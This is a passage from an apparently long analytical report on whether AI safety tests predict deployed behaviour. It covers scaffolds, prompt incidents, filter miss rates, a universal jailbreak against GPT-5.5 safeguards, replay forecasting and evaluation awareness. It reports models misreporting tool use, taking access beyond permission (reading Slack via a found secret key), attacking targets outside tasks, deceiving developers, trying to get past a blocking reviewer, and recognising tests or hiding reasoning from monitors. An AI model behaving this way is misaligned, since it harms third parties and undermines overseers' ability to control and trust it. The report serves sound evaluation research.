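Gringras looked for an explanation in the smaller questions that the models wrote for their workers. In runs where some of these questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% in the other runs. Opus 4.6 repeated such details in about half of its runs and Llama 4 in about a quarter. But DeepSeek repeated them more often than Opus and lost only 4.2 points, so the repetition can't be the whole explanation. The analysis was exploratory and showed only a correlation.

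### How much of the fall came from the test itself

One could object that scaffolds hardly matter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. However, the 0.5% is roughly what a 7-point fall in one of four set-ups should produce. The four average rates are 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, and their variance is about 0.0009. A result that can only be safe or unsafe, and is safe 73.7% of the time, has a variance of

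p(1 − p) = 0.737 × 0.263 ≈ 0.19

and 0.0009 is a little under 0.5% of that. The small percentage and the 7.3 points therefore describe much the same finding in different units.

Benchmarks explain more of the variance because they differ widely in difficulty. In direct use, the models gave safe answers to 90.8% of the BBQ questions but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. These differences in difficulty are a good reason not to combine the benchmarks into one safety score, but they matter less to a developer who compares the old and new versions of a product on the same benchmark.

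Question format is a more serious problem. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open version. The open versions raised scores by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, and lowered them by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. The format also changed the ranking: GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in multiple choice, and Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic with open questions. Software scored the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open ones, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

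Much of the 7.3-point fall may therefore have come from giving a multiple-choice test to a system that discards the choices. Ordinary user questions don't come with answer choices, so this problem wouldn't affect them. Gringras accepts that the fall does not straightforwardly reflect weaker safety training, but notes that anyone who ran these benchmarks on such a system would see the same fall.

A scaffold might also drop something more important than answer options, such as a warning or the system prompt. In the traced runs, every map-reduce worker received words from the system prompt. In a small pilot with a different scaffold, the Recursive Language Model, most calls kept the answer options but none kept the original system prompt.

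Two scaffolds of the same type can also have different effects. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers a form of map-reduce in which the workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, it lowered accuracy by 4 points, compared with 28 for Gringras's version. Knowing that a product uses map-reduce is therefore of little help in predicting the size of the effect, as is knowing that a model copy uses GPTQ.

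Gringras built most of the test software with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and an earlier Claude model had written the sycophancy questions. Small choices about prompts or scoring could have favoured Opus, though it still had the largest map-reduce loss of the six models. With Opus excluded from the analysis, map-reduce still reduced safe answers by 5.6 points, but the small effects of ReAct and the critic were no longer statistically significant. Gringras recommends that an independent team repeat the work with software built using a different model. The benchmarks also leave out the most severe harms, such as help with weapons, so it is unclear whether scaffolds affect those harms in the same way.

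### The wording of a prompt

The wording of an instruction can matter more than the number of steps in a scaffold. Gringras compared four-call chains that differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for bias. With mild wording, accuracy on BBQ stayed within 4 points of direct use for all six models. With insistent wording, it fell for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models answered "cannot be determined" more often, even when the passage contained the answer. An equally insistent warning about misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, by as much as 18.7 points for Llama 4. Gringras did not run the planned significance tests on these results, but the differences between models are large.

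In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the company's timeline. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that prepared Grok's input, and the new code included the outdated instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

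xAI said it had noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and experimented with the instructions to find out which were responsible. Its statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, blamed three passages. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply like a human, keep things engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

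A company might reasonably tell a customer-service chatbot to match the tone of a message, but on X the same instruction led Grok to mirror extremist posts, as The Decoder explained. The harm depended on the people using the system as well as on the prompt, so tests with polite questions could easily have missed it. A test with the current, approved prompt would also have missed it, because the outdated instruction came from elsewhere in the code. Only a test of the complete input that reached the model could have revealed the problem.

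xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by Wccftech. There are reasons to doubt that the model had no part in it. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed out that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. She also thought that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed. Musk himself said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

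If xAI's experiments were sound, Grok would not have behaved this way without the three passages. Other models might have responded differently to them. Gringras found that the same instruction could lower one model's score by 2 points and another's by 22, so Grok may have been unusually sensitive to these three. xAI also had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text, which it could delete in minutes, rather than a model that had been expensive to train. It removed the outdated code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

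A tool can make a model's answers depend on content from outside the configuration. About a week later, xAI reported that users who asked Grok 4 for its surname were getting undesirable answers. Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, Grok 4 looked up what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that, according to the xAI statement in another post by Willison (2025). xAI changed the prompts to address both problems.

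Before the meme spread, the surname question might have produced a harmless answer in testing, even with the same weights, prompt and search tool. Web content keeps changing after release, so a retest at release cannot fully cover a system that searches the web. Continued monitoring seems more useful than a retest for this kind of fault.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A prompt change also contributed to a later problem with Anthropic's Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company found three causes, all in the product around the model. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while Claude was thinking.

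On 26 March, engineers shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the tool deleted it again at every later turn. Anthropic said this made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026). The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

To make Claude less wordy, Anthropic added a prompt instruction on 16 April that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, according to LeadDev. It withdrew the instruction four days later because the quality of Claude's code had suffered. Anthropic said the instruction lowered code quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it with an older prompt might not have revealed the problem.

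Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. An automated test without an hour's pause would never have triggered the bug that deleted reasoning, which helps explain why that problem did not show up at first. InfoQ adds that the API was unaffected, so tests run through it would have missed all three faults.

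These faults reduced the quality of Claude's work but are not evidence that it became more harmful. They are still relevant to safety tests because each came from a deliberate product change that Anthropic presumably judged minor. A safety fault that appeared only in long or interrupted sessions would have been just as hard to reproduce.

### A model and a filter tested separately

Safety filters should make small changes to a model less dangerous, but how much protection a filter gives depends on the answers it has to judge. If D is the event that the model writes a disallowed answer and M is the event that the filter misses it, the share of hostile prompts that lead to harm is

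P(D and M) = P(D) × P(M | D)

Suppose a model gives disallowed answers to 1% of hostile prompts and a safety filter misses 5% of those answers. Out of 100,000 hostile prompts, 1,000 lead to disallowed answers, and 50 of those answers reach the user. After the developer updates the model, it still gives disallowed answers to 1% of the prompts, but it words them differently, and the filter now misses 40% of them. As a result, 400 disallowed answers reach the user, eight times as many as before.

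The model still scores 1% on its own benchmark, and the filter still scores 5% on its own because that benchmark consists of stored answers written by older models. P(M | D) depends on both the model and the filter, so the developer can measure it only by running the filter on the new model's answers. From the model's score alone, the developer can be sure only that no more than 1% get through, and that limit is twenty times the original rate.

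The missing test need not take much work. If the new model gives disallowed answers to 1% of hostile prompts, about 10,000 prompts would produce 100 such answers. That is easily enough to tell a filter that misses 5% of them from one that misses 40%. Most of the effort would go into collecting the disallowed answers, and developers already collect some of these when they test the model.

Filters can have several parts of their own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests of that model, describes a two-stage monitor for cybersecurity. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity at all. If it does, a slower reasoning model judges the answer and blocks it if the risk is high. When the first stage misses a share m₁ of the dangerous answers and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the total share missed is

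m = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

In a hypothetical two-stage monitor, the first stage misses 4% of the answers it should flag and the second misses 5% of those passed to it, so the monitor misses 8.8% overall. If a model update made answers about cyberattacks harder to recognise and the first stage's miss rate rose to 20%, the total would rise to 24%, even if the second stage performed as well as before on its own benchmark. Improving the second stage would not help, because it never receives the answers that the first stage misses.

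Layers can also make up for each other's weaknesses, and testing them separately would miss this too. When outside experts attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards against biological misuse, sustained attempts got disallowed answers from the model itself, so it would have failed the test on its own. But OpenAI reports that its classifier identified the relevant high-priority cases and that the final launch configuration blocked all the severe cases the testers had found and verified.

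### The safeguards that UK AISI could not verify

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave the model's cybersecurity safeguards to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to OpenAI, the institute found a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the safeguards that worked for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied and also in longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent. Experts took six hours to develop it.

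OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The institute could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration issue. OpenAI does not explain the issue. It says it remains committed to working with the institute on safeguards.

Other red teams continued to test the system as OpenAI changed it. The company reports that the final launch configuration blocked all the severe cyber jailbreaks that these teams had found and verified. This is useful evidence from the correct configuration, but it mainly concerns attacks that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI would have needed a new attempt on the final version to learn whether someone who had defeated an earlier version in six hours could defeat the final one as quickly, or at all.

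OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its strongest set of safeguards to date. That may be true, but for the cyber safeguards the claim rested on OpenAI's own account and on tests it had commissioned. The case also shows that testing the exact deployed configuration can be hard even when the developer and the outside tester both want to do it. Developers and outside testers could reduce the risk of testing the wrong configuration by comparing a list of versions and settings before the test begins, and by sending a few requests with known results to confirm that the filters are on.

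### One result for several products

A developer may also apply one product's test results to another. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro. The two share the same underlying model, but Pro uses more computing power to work on an answer in parallel. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought this setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

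GPT-5.5 and Pro scored differently on some of those tests. On questions about the practical know-how needed to create biological threats, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% when OpenAI excluded refusals, while Pro scored just above it at 81.67%. On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and Pro 39.26%. OpenAI had decided beforehand to investigate further only if a score rose 30 points above the previous model's, so neither result triggered a review.

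Using the standard version as a proxy mattered little in this case because OpenAI was already treating the whole launch as "High" capability in biology, which activates stricter safeguards. For a model just below that threshold, a similar gap between the standard and Pro versions could have affected whether those safeguards were applied. The proxy is therefore safer when the standard version's results are far from the threshold, or when the developer has already assumed the worse case.

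A model's abilities can also keep improving as computing power increases well beyond the budget of a typical test. UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated networks, and performance was still improving at that limit. Testing the standard version for dangerous abilities could therefore understate what Pro users can do. Extra reasoning might also affect refusals, by making a model either more careful or more willing to find a justification for answering. OpenAI's main table of disallowed content gives results for GPT-5.5 but not separately for Pro.

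A proxy can also leave out the filters. Using replayed conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns might violate its harassment policy before any other safeguard acted. It expects the real rate to be lower because the filters will catch some of these answers. If the estimate is accurate and the filters only remove bad answers, the estimate is a sensible upper bound on the real rate. But testing without the filters would not detect the failure in the earlier example, where the model's rate stayed at 1% while the filter became eight times worse.

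The choice of prompts makes an even larger difference. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, OpenAI judged 17.8% of GPT-5.5's answers to be unsafe in the harassment category, roughly 300 times the estimate for ordinary traffic. The methods are not identical, so the ratio is approximate, but neither figure could substitute for the other.

Customers using the same model can have different safeguards. Verified security professionals in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme get more permissive versions, and OpenAI may move a suspicious account to a more restrictive one. OpenAI's thresholds for action also vary between products. When GPT-5.5 operates a computer, a policy in its instructions determines which actions require the user's confirmation, and API developers can replace that policy with their own. OpenAI's test of the default policy can't show how well a developer's replacement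 works.

Not every variant needs a full set of tests. A confirmation policy has no obvious effect on whether the model can design a protein, so OpenAI could reuse the biology results for variants that differ only in this policy. Reusing the results on accidental file deletion would be harder to justify, because asking for confirmation may prevent such deletions.

### Tests of earlier checkpoints

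Outside testers need time, so developers often give them a checkpoint before training has finished. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two such checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters off. OpenAI published the system card two weeks later. OpenAI says the checkpoints "differ slightly" from the deployed model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the deployed version and report any differences. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation each received what OpenAI calls a representative launch checkpoint, along with one that refused less often.

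Turning off filters and reducing refusals helps testers assess a model's worst-case behavior, but using an earlier checkpoint does not. Developers test earlier checkpoints to fit the release schedule, and the results apply to the released model only if the remaining training barely changes the properties being tested.

A later checkpoint of the same model can give noticeably different test results. UK AISI tested one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer checkpoint, which achieved stronger cyber results, including the first completion of both of the institute's simulated networks. Anyone who relied only on the earlier test would have underestimated the model's ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

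"Slightly" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what changed. A final round of training on writing style may barely change a model's knowledge of biology but alter how often it refuses, while further training on programming could affect its cyber abilities. SecureBio's plan to rerun its tests is a good way to find out, but the results would come after people had started using the model. It would be faster to give both checkpoints a short set of the most informative questions before release and repeat the longer evaluation only if the answers diverged.

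## Offline tests and the replay of real conversations

Offline evaluations are especially good for comparing two checkpoints before release. A developer can run the same prompts on every candidate without exposing users to bad answers. The developer can also test situations that seldom arise in ordinary use, rather than discovering a weakness only after it has harmed someone. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the testing company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks that hide instructions in outside content to take control of an AI agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

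Repeating a test helps only if the test is set up correctly. On 3 September, OpenAI published Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. It revised them on 22 September because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

Offline evaluations are worse at predicting r(deployed), the rate of harm in use, partly because somebody has to think of a failure before writing a test for it. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI was not yet tracking this "calculator hacking" when it released the model.

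The prompts are also deliberately unusual. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. On these, the share of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% for GPT-5.2 to 2.9% for GPT-5.4. In actual use, the rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. A model can get worse at the hardest requests while improving on the common ones, which make up most of what users send.

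Evaluation awareness can make a forecast too optimistic, as noted earlier, but a model may also behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by always adjusting the score in the same direction.

### How OpenAI replays conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by testing new models on old conversations. They took a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. For each message, they kept the preceding conversation, deleted the old model's reply and everything after it, and had the candidate model write a new reply.

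An automated audit searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind they wanted to track, the researchers gave a grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, a fixed set of instructions and used the share of replies it flagged as their forecast. After release, they applied the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compared the resulting rate with the forecast.

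The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with account details and identifying information removed. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made forecasts for 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

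They compared replay with two simpler forecasts. For the first, they converted scores on the Challenging Prompts into expected rates, using the relationship between the two in earlier releases. For the second, they assumed that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but not all of them were made in advance. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the test environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team analysed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only in retrospect.

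### Forecasts and outcomes

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate for a disallowed-content category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), about as many as random guessing would.

Part of the gap comes from the extremism category. The Challenging Prompts produced no unsafe extremism answers from any model, so they predicted no change three times, and Williams and colleagues counted all three predictions as wrong. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, replay was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16. Replay was still more accurate, but the number of cases is small.

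Its forecasts of the actual rates were less consistent. The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last two columns give the factor by which each forecast was too high or too low.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4 in use | Replay error | Error if assumed unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
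| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted this almost exactly. A developer who relied on the previous model's rate would have had no warning of the increase. But replay also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and its rate tripled too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 releases.

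To compare the methods overall, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a penalty. If a forecast rate is p and the grader later flags K of N replies, the penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower number is better. The formula punishes a forecast severely if it puts a rate near zero and the behaviour then turns out to be fairly common. Replay had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher than that of the no-change assumption. A result at least this favourable to replay would occur about 66% of the time if neither method were better (p = 0.66). Calculator hacking accounts for much of this, though replay would have been marginally behind even without it.

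Williams and colleagues stress that replay did better where rates changed a lot. Its estimates were closer than those from assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. This comparison makes replay look somewhat better than it is, because assuming no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group, and a developer can't know before release which categories will be in that group.

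The advantage over the Challenging Prompts is also uncertain. For the forecasts that the team registered before release, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). After the improvements to the test environment and some corrections, the p-value was 0.047, but the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes and doesn't treat the result as confirmation. On this evidence, a forecast of a sharp rise is worth investigating before release, but a forecast of a fall is a poor reason to skip other tests.

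### Why the largest forecasts failed

A replay forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the test environment differs from the product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. If r(A→B) is the rate when model A answers conversations that people had with model B, then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

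The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. The first factor on the right measures the effect of using older conversations, because both of its rates use the same model and test environment. The second measures the effect of the environment, because both of its rates use the same model and source of conversations.

Suppose the forecast is 4 cases per 100,000, a replay of the new model's own conversations gives 5, and the real rate is 20. Using older conversations then made the forecast too low by a fifth, and the replay environment made it too low by a further factor of four. The two errors can also cancel out, so a forecast may be right by luck.

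For GPT-5.4, differences between the test and production environments caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is some of the most direct evidence that matching the production set-up matters, because the comparison uses the same model and conversations from the same deployment. Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser, so it would plausibly be especially sensitive to differences in the surrounding software.

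Williams and colleagues don't establish which difference was responsible, but they suspect that they generated the replies with different software from the system that served users. They say they have since fixed this. The results also give some support to the view that a rough match is often enough, since most forecasts were within a factor of two even though the environment was imperfect for all 20 categories. But nobody could tell beforehand that calculator hacking would be the exception.

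Even if a test matched the deployment environment, the conversations would still change over time. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between neighbouring releases. OpenAI also edited system prompts during those weeks, so not all of the variation came from users. The researchers drew conversations from a long period to get a broad sample, but they now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

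### Evaluation awareness in tests and replays

Replayed conversations looked much less like tests than conventional evaluations did. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with replays and several conventional evaluations, including programming tasks, mathematics problems and tests for scheming. They used three measures. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from a test. Monitoring models searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and also for "metagaming", OpenAI's term for any thoughts about graders or oversight.

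| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The judge mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its near-perfect score shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise these tests when asked, but not that the model behaved differently in all of them. The 26.8% is an average over 15 scheming tests. One test about sabotaging safety research supplied more than half of the samples and had a rate of 43.7%, while eight others had a rate of zero.

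Newer models may be more likely to recognize a replayed conversation as a test. When OpenAI replayed programming tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%. These were agent tasks with simulated tools, so the difference from the GPT-5.2 study could be due to the setting as well as the model.

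Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated far more often in conventional tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems. It did so in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

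These figures include only awareness that the model states. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. If later models continue in this direction, a low rate of stated awareness will become less reassuring.

### Replaying agents that use tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result can depend on files or services that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to the live services would make the test more realistic, but the model could delete real data or leak a real secret.

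Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some services. The simulator could return the original result if the candidate repeated a command from the original run. For a new command, it could often run the command in the copied code or make an informed guess.

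To check the simulation, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. A replay of GPT-5.4 on its own programming traffic also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. All of this work used about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff, whose requests and working environments may differ from those of customers.

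OpenAI has since used the method in its safety reports. For GPT-5.5, it forecast slightly more low-severity misbehaviour than for GPT-5.4. The new model sometimes treated existing work as its own or started changing code when the user had only asked a question. More serious cases occurred at a rate of 0.01% for both models. OpenAI warned that some of its replay estimates, including some for ordinary chats, still had significant biases.

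OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, looking for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one flagged Astra run, the user had asked for an investigation of duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used the key to read Slack messages without asking permission. Astra received fewer flags overall but searched for credentials more often than Sol.

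A gap of 34 to 73 is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing two models in the same replay is also safer than forecasting a single rate, because a fault in the environment may affect both models about equally and leave the ratio roughly right. This argument is weaker when one model recognizes tests more often than the other. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, but this can't correct for awareness that neither model expressed. The simulation was also a little less convincing than before, with the judge choosing the simulated version 42.6% of the time.

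### Public conversations and outside checks

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because OpenAI's conversations are private. They could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. The resulting predictions of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

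*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this work to five OpenAI models. In that study, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to check a limit such as 10 cases per 100,000. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

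Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for deception and similar categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for answers that concealed uncertainty, presumably because it is hard to tell that a model was unsure without reading its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those 11 closely matched. But the judge was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but this is limited reassurance because it was also from OpenAI.

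Sheahan and Carroll both worked on the main replay study, so the WildChat results are not an independent replication. OpenAI employees developed the method, chose the categories and controlled the data. They published results unfavourable to replay and corrected a transcription error that had made replay look better. Still, an outside group with access to private conversations could check what OpenAI had no particular reason to question, such as whether its graders miss certain kinds of harm.

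### Conversations that replay leaves out

The main study excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, the API, the Codex programming tool and conversations with attached files. It also excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People with sensitive questions may be more likely to choose a Temporary Chat, so the excluded conversations could have a different rate of harm.

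Old conversations also can't show how people will use a new feature. When OpenAI added Intelligent UI to ChatGPT with GPT-6, it had no past conversations using the feature to replay. The same applies to a new tool, or to a model so much more capable that people start using it for different work.

Each replay covers only one reply, and the earlier replies come from the old model. Preliminary experiments with several replies didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. Even so, one reply may not reveal a harm that builds up gradually, such as a user's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot. Replay underestimated that category threefold for GPT-5.4, although the error could have other causes.

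Replaying real conversations mostly cannot detect very rare harms. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. Developers still need written tests and red teaming to look for such rare harms.

### Tests without safeguards

Some offline tests differ from the product on purpose. OpenAI ran many of Astra's tests without the usual safeguards to examine the model itself. This can distort a comparison between two versions. In simulated workplaces with deliberately confusing instructions and permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of runs, while Astra did so in 3.4%. When OpenAI added its confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting, Sol's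 rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. Users get this policy by default, so they would see a much smaller improvement from the new model than the first test suggests.

The case for removing safeguards is stronger when testers want to know the most a model can do. If the model fails, the result is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough and the model did not hide its ability. If it succeeds, they still don't know how often the product would help an attacker, because the filters might stop nearly every attempt or very few. UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5's safeguards, which is a good reason not to assume that filters will always work.

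The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several models with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off "to measure underlying capability", as OpenAI put it. It also gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like human attackers. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

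An offline test can therefore cause harm even though it has no users. According to CyberScoop, the institute said that the test conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public" and that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The 10 runs out of 122 therefore don't estimate how often customers' agents will attack strangers, but they do show that, if nothing stops them, some models will go further beyond their instructions than the institute had expected.

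For GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI used simulated tools instead, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. The institute gave Astra a difficult hacking task in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the task, for example by writing malicious code for open-source software and inventing identities to deceive the software's developers. When the institute's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a fuller account from 28 September 2026, which found that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

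The released product could misbehave more often than these rates. Testing a model without filters and with extra tools can give a reasonable upper limit on its ability, but its willingness to attack depends heavily on the situation. The change in instructions reduced the rate thirtyfold, and customers will write instructions that UK AISI never tried. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking harmful actions, so Astra's suspicions do not prove that it would behave well in a real environment.

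OpenAI's test of a similar temptation gave the opposite ranking. The company placed vulnerable services near some very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether a model would attack them to get the answer. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. A developer with only this result would have concluded that Astra was far more likely to stay within its task. Both results may be accurate for the situations tested, but neither is a safe basis for predicting how the two models compare in use.

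Removing a safeguard can also hide a problem. Codex has a reviewing model that can block a dangerous command. In tests at maximum effort, Sol tried to get around such a block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. The tests would have missed this behavior if OpenAI had removed the reviewer. UK AISI could run its Astra scenarios again with the classifiers on, as in the released version, to see how many attacks they stop and whether Astra gives up when they do.

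## Trials in live use: shadow runs, canary releases and staged rollouts

Replay tests an update on old conversations in a copy of the product. A live trial uses the product itself and whatever people send it that day, so it can reveal differences between the product and the copy that nobody had noticed.

### Who is exposed and what each trial can reveal

| Trial | Who is exposed | What the developer measures | What should stop it | Mismatches it can reveal |
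|---|---|---|---|---|
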